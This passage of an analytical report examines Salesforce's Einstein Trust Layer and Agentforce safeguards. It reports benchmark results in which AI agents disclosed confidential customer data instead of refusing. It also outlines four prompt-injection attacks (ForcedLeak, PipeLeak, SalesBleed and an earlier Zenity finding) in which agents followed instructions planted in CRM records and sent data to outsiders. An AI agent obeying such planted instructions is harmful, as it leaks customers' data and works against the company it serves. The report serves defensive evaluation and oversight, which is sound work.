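In its developer documentation, Salesforce lists grounding in CRM data "to ensure accuracy" among the layer's protections. Further down the same page, it warns that models sometimes fabricate answers and can produce biased or harmful text. It then tells customers, "You're ultimately responsible for any LLM-generated response you share with your customers."

Customers should heed the warning. Grounding gives the model the real date of Clark's order, but the model can still misstate it. If the record itself is out of date, even an answer that matches it will be wrong. Toxicity scoring doesn't catch either error, because a polite sentence with a false delivery date scores close to 0.

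Salesforce advises people to check most answers. This works well when an employee is reviewing a draft email but poorly for agents, which companies often buy to answer customers without an employee checking the replies. In its FAQ, Salesforce leaves that risk with the buyer, writing that the customer "assumes all responsibility for Agent output".

Salesforce's acceptable use policy for AI also makes customers responsible for judging whether their use is safe and for telling people when they are dealing with an automated agent. If a customer uses the software in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as whether to grant a loan, a person must make the final decision and consider more than the software's recommendation.

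In Salesforce's *SFDC Terms of Use* (2025), published by a reseller to government agencies, customers agree that their purchase doesn't depend on Salesforce's public comments about future features. Under a clause like that, a customer that bought the layer in July 2023 because it had heard about masking in June would have had little ground to complain that the feature was missing.

### What the certificates cover

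Salesforce can also show customers the work of outside auditors. Its *Agentforce & Einstein Platform*, a list of compliance documents, includes a SOC 2 report dated November 13, 2026, in which an independent auditor assesses the company's security controls. It also includes, from the same month, a summary of a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. Salesforce holds certificates under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, a similar standard for AI. The audits and certificates are evidence that Salesforce has procedures and that outsiders examine them, but they don't measure how many names the masking misses or how often a grounded answer is false.

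Buyers also have to check which products an audit covers. Salesforce's April 2026 documentation lists Agentforce among the services under SOC 2, but not Prompt Builder or Service Replies, two of the places where masking still works. The November report may cover them, since its title refers to the "AI Platform" as well as Agentforce.

Salesforce's documents conflict on payment cards. Salesforce listed PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, among Agentforce's attestations in the 2025 FAQ. In the 2026 documentation, it leaves PCI DSS off the list of audits and forbids customers to submit card numbers. Salesforce describes the FAQ as informational only, so a company that wants its agent to take card details should follow the documentation.

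## How well do the safeguards work, and what have outsiders found?

Salesforce has published test scores for the models that detect toxic text and prompt injection, but no error rate for masking. Security researchers have mostly tested whether an outsider can get a company's own agent to misuse the company's data. They showed four times in 2025 and 2026 that this was possible.

### Salesforce's scores for its detectors

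The published scores belong to SFR-Guard, the family of safety models of which some run in the Trust Layer. Salesforce reports them as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Salesforce multiplies the result by 100, so a perfect detector would score 100.

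| Model | Developer | Public tests | Salesforce's private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Guard | Salesforce | 83.3 | 93 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 81.7 | 74 |
| WildGuard | AI2 and the University of Washington | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 78.7 | 84.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 71.3 | 71 |

Salesforce gives only a combined score, and a score of 83 can describe very different detectors. A detector that catches 72% of harmful texts, with 99% of its flags correct, scores about 83 but would let a lot of abuse through to customers. Another could get about the same score by catching 99% of harmful texts, but more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong, and the false alarms would annoy employees.

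SFR-Guard's lead is small on the public tests and much larger on the private ones, which contain about 10,000 texts. The private texts come from Salesforce employees' use of AI and from anonymized customer interactions, and Salesforce added harmful examples by altering harmless ones. It trained SFR-Guard on similar material. The private result is still relevant because the detectors have to judge business text. But outsiders can't rerun the test, check the labels or find out how closely the test texts resemble the training texts. A fixed set of texts also can't show what happens when an attacker keeps rewording a message until it gets through.

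Customers can't work out the Trust Layer's error rate from these scores either. Salesforce gives one score for a family of models with 50 million to 8 billion parameters, without saying which model produced it. The public tests also cover bias, copyright and attempts to get around a model's safety training, so a good average could hide a weak result on toxicity. Harmful texts are probably rarer in everyday business than in a test built to contain them, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

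In an article on prompt injection, Salesforce says it also uses an internal tool called fuzzai to find inputs that fool the Trust Layer's injection detector and other detectors, and then improves the next version.

### A test of whether models keep secrets

Salesforce's research division has also published much less flattering results. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models as agents on made-up company data in a real Salesforce environment. The models included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Of the 4,280 queries the researchers wrote, 3,800 covered 19 kinds of business task, such as routing a support case or checking a quote against company policy, and 480 were requests for confidential information.

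When the query contained everything it needed, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 58% of the tasks for a company that sells to consumers and 54% for one that sells to other businesses. When it had to get the details from a simulated user over several turns, those rates fell to 30% and about 35%. In nine of a sample of 20 failures in conversation, the model had not collected all the necessary information.

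The confidential queries asked for other customers' personal details, internal business figures or unpublished company rules, and the models should have refused them all. With ordinary instructions, they refused between 0% and 2.1% of single queries and between 0% and 2.9% of those in conversation. The 2.1% figure comes from the business-to-business company and represents five refusals in 240 queries.

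The researchers then added explicit instructions to decline requests for sensitive information. The table gives single-query results for five of the nine models. The task figures cover two kinds of customer-facing task.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
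| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

The instructions helped, but even the most cautious model failed to refuse more than a third of the confidential queries, and its refusal rate fell to 47.9% in conversation. The model that did best on the tasks refused only about a quarter of the confidential queries, and it did worse on the tasks with the new instructions. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better on the tasks with the instructions, but it barely followed them.

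The researchers counted a response as a failure unless the agent declined or showed that it knew the information was confidential. An agent that looked for a phone number and didn't find it therefore failed, even though it leaked nothing.

Huang and colleagues tested models from early 2025, not the Trust Layer. They gave the agents direct tools for searching the company's data, whereas a well-configured Agentforce agent can't read records that its account isn't allowed to see. Newer models may also refuse far more often. Still, the results support a warning against relying on instructions, instead of access rules, to keep customers' data private.

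### Assessments without tests

In 2025, Shrivastava and Gupta compared zero data retention in Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot. They concluded that both products achieve it, Salesforce through contracts and Microsoft through the policies of its own Azure cloud. They thought Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own machines, might have a "slight edge in oversight". But Salesforce also sends some of its prompts to Azure, so the difference is smaller than it seems.

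The researchers worked from the two vendors' literature and left testing for later. They define a "retention risk" that is zero when no trace of a prompt survives, but they never measure it for either product, so they show only that both companies promise zero retention. They also describe masking as a step in how Agentforce handles prompts, although Salesforce has turned it off for agents.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that works on AI policy, lists the Einstein Trust Layer in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry describes the layer's functions much as Salesforce does and includes no use cases. Below it, the OECD states that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed" by the organization or its members, so the listing is not a certification, though a buyer could easily mistake it for one.

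No independent test of the layer's masking or toxicity scoring seems to be public. *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that no one has published independent attacks on the part of Agentforce that carries out agents' actions. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, said in IT Brew's *What experts think about Agentforce's data privacy* (2025) that the company does "robust" testing of agents' behavior. In the same article, Brian Soby of the security company AppOmni advised customers to do their own meaningful security evaluation.

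### Four attacks on agents

All four attacks used prompt injection. Agents in CRM software are especially vulnerable to it because much of what they read was written by strangers, such as prospective customers and people with complaints. The three companies that did the research, Zenity, Noma Security and Capsule Security, all work in AI security and benefit when buyers worry about agents. But Salesforce changed its software after each finding, which is good evidence that the weaknesses were real.

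Zenity presented the first of these weaknesses at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. It would have let an attacker change customers' email addresses in the CRM records and receive messages meant for them, which threatened the accuracy of the data as well as its secrecy. Salesforce confirmed to the press that it had fixed the weakness on July 11, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

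Noma reported the second, ForcedLeak, on July 28, 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and began enforcing its main fix on September 8, according to Martin (2025) in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*. The weakness put customers' contact details, information about sales in progress and internal communications at risk. Its severity score was 9.4 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

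Salesforce said it had released patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. In a statement to SecurityWeek, it also called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area" (*Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*). It declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had used ForcedLeak to steal data.

Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, an AI agent flaw, in April 2026. The flaw put data about sales leads at risk from outsiders who had no account with the company, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Capsule showed that an agent could give away many records at once.

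Salesforce at first disputed how much of this was its responsibility. It accepted that the prompt injection worked but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", according to a CSO Online report republished by longform.social, because customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. TechTarget's *News brief* noted the criticism that requiring approval undermines the autonomy of agents. The criticism has some force because companies buy agents to save employees from handling every step. But approving an outgoing email takes much less time than writing it, and the approval comes at the point where the harm would occur.

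Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now requires human confirmation by default when agents act by email, according to Claw Times, citing VentureBeat. The new default is better than Salesforce's first response because it also protects customers who never look at the setting. But it may not cover every agent. According to Adversa AI, custom actions can send emails without confirmation unless the customer turns it on for each action.

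*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that attackers exploited the weakness in practice. This isn't good evidence of a real theft, because the OECD labels the text as AI-generated and not its official view, and the press accounts describe a demonstration by Capsule.

Zenity reported the fourth weakness, SalesBleed, in June 2026. Salesforce completed the fix on August 18, and Zenity published its findings on September 24. In Zenity's demonstration, the agent revealed company names and deal sizes, but Zenity wrote that an attacker could have requested anything the agent could look up, including accounts and contacts. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported the fix but quoted no statement from Salesforce. SalesBleed is the most troubling of the four because it bypassed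 the protection Salesforce had introduced against ForcedLeak a year earlier.

### What limits a misled agent

Zero data retention would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the model provider plays no part in the theft. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions can look up William Clark's orders and send them to the stranger, using access the company granted it.

Salesforce's permission checks offer only partial protection. In an article on designing prompts for agents, Salesforce explains that Agentforce checks an action proposed by the model before carrying it out, including whether the user has permission. This stops an agent from exceeding its rights. But if the agent is allowed to read a customer's orders and to send emails, it can pass the check at both steps and still email the orders to a stranger.

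The Decoder reported that Zenity distinguishes between soft and hard boundaries. Soft boundaries are instructions or training meant to make the model behave, or statistical filters meant to spot bad text. Hard boundaries make an action technically impossible. The Trust Layer's added instructions and its toxicity detector are soft boundaries. A filter that stops most attacks still makes an attacker's work harder, so Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury goes too far when he calls such a boundary "imaginary". But an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

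The cloud company AWS and the security training organization SANS give similar advice, according to *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026). They regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions and recommend "default-deny" access, under which an agent can reach only what someone has explicitly allowed. Agentforce customers are responsible for much of this work. As Soby told IT Brew, if an agent is able to do something, "it's because the customer gave them the ability to do it." That understates Salesforce's responsibility a little, since its own software needed fixing in all four cases, but narrower access would have left less data for each attack to reach.

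Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs on September 8, 2025. An administrator lists the outside web domains that the company's agents need, and Salesforce blocks the rest. Salesforce intended this to ensure that "no malicious links are called or generated" through prompt injection (The Hacker News, 2025). It made the rule mandatory even though customers' agents could stop working properly if a necessary domain was missing from the list, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explained.

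*One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, credits Salesforce for its list of allowed web addresses. When an agent's answer in the Salesforce web app contains an address that isn't on the list, the software replaces it with a notice, so the browser can't send data there and the employee can't click a false login link. PromptArmor adds that this covers only part of the risk, because agents can also act through tools, where other defenses such as human approval are needed. PipeLeak and SalesBleed show both the value and the limits of the rule. In PipeLeak, the data left by email, which a list of web addresses doesn't govern. In SalesBleed, the rule itself had a flaw, but Salesforce could find and close it, which nobody has managed for prompt injection as a whole.

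PromptArmor also recommends masking as a defense for agents, overlooking that Salesforce has turned masking off for agents. It recommends the Trust Layer's setting for detecting prompt injection too, which is still in beta. Based on the terms for beta features, PromptArmor says Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who turn the setting on. If so, customers have to give up some control over their data to get better protection against data theft.

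The newest defense, A2X Guard, which Salesforce introduced on December 3, 2026, checks conversations between a company's systems and outside agents, such as a shopping assistant that asks for a refund for a customer. It checks each message against the whole conversation so far and the company's written policies, and scores 17 kinds of risk. Depending on limits set by the company, it lets the message through, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. Using the whole conversation helps catch an agent that asks for slightly more with each message until it receives something it shouldn't, which filters that judge one message at a time can miss.

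*Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a study for Salesforce, tested the guard on 391 conversations containing 1,608 policy violations. The guard caught 75% of the violations, missing roughly 400, and wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless messages. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose OpenAI model given the same rules, caught 79% but flagged about a third of the harmless messages, too many for people to review. The guard also took less than a tenth as long. These results are useful, and Salesforce was open about the slightly lower catch rate. But the guard checks messages from visiting agents, whereas in ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed the malicious instructions were in the company's own CRM records.
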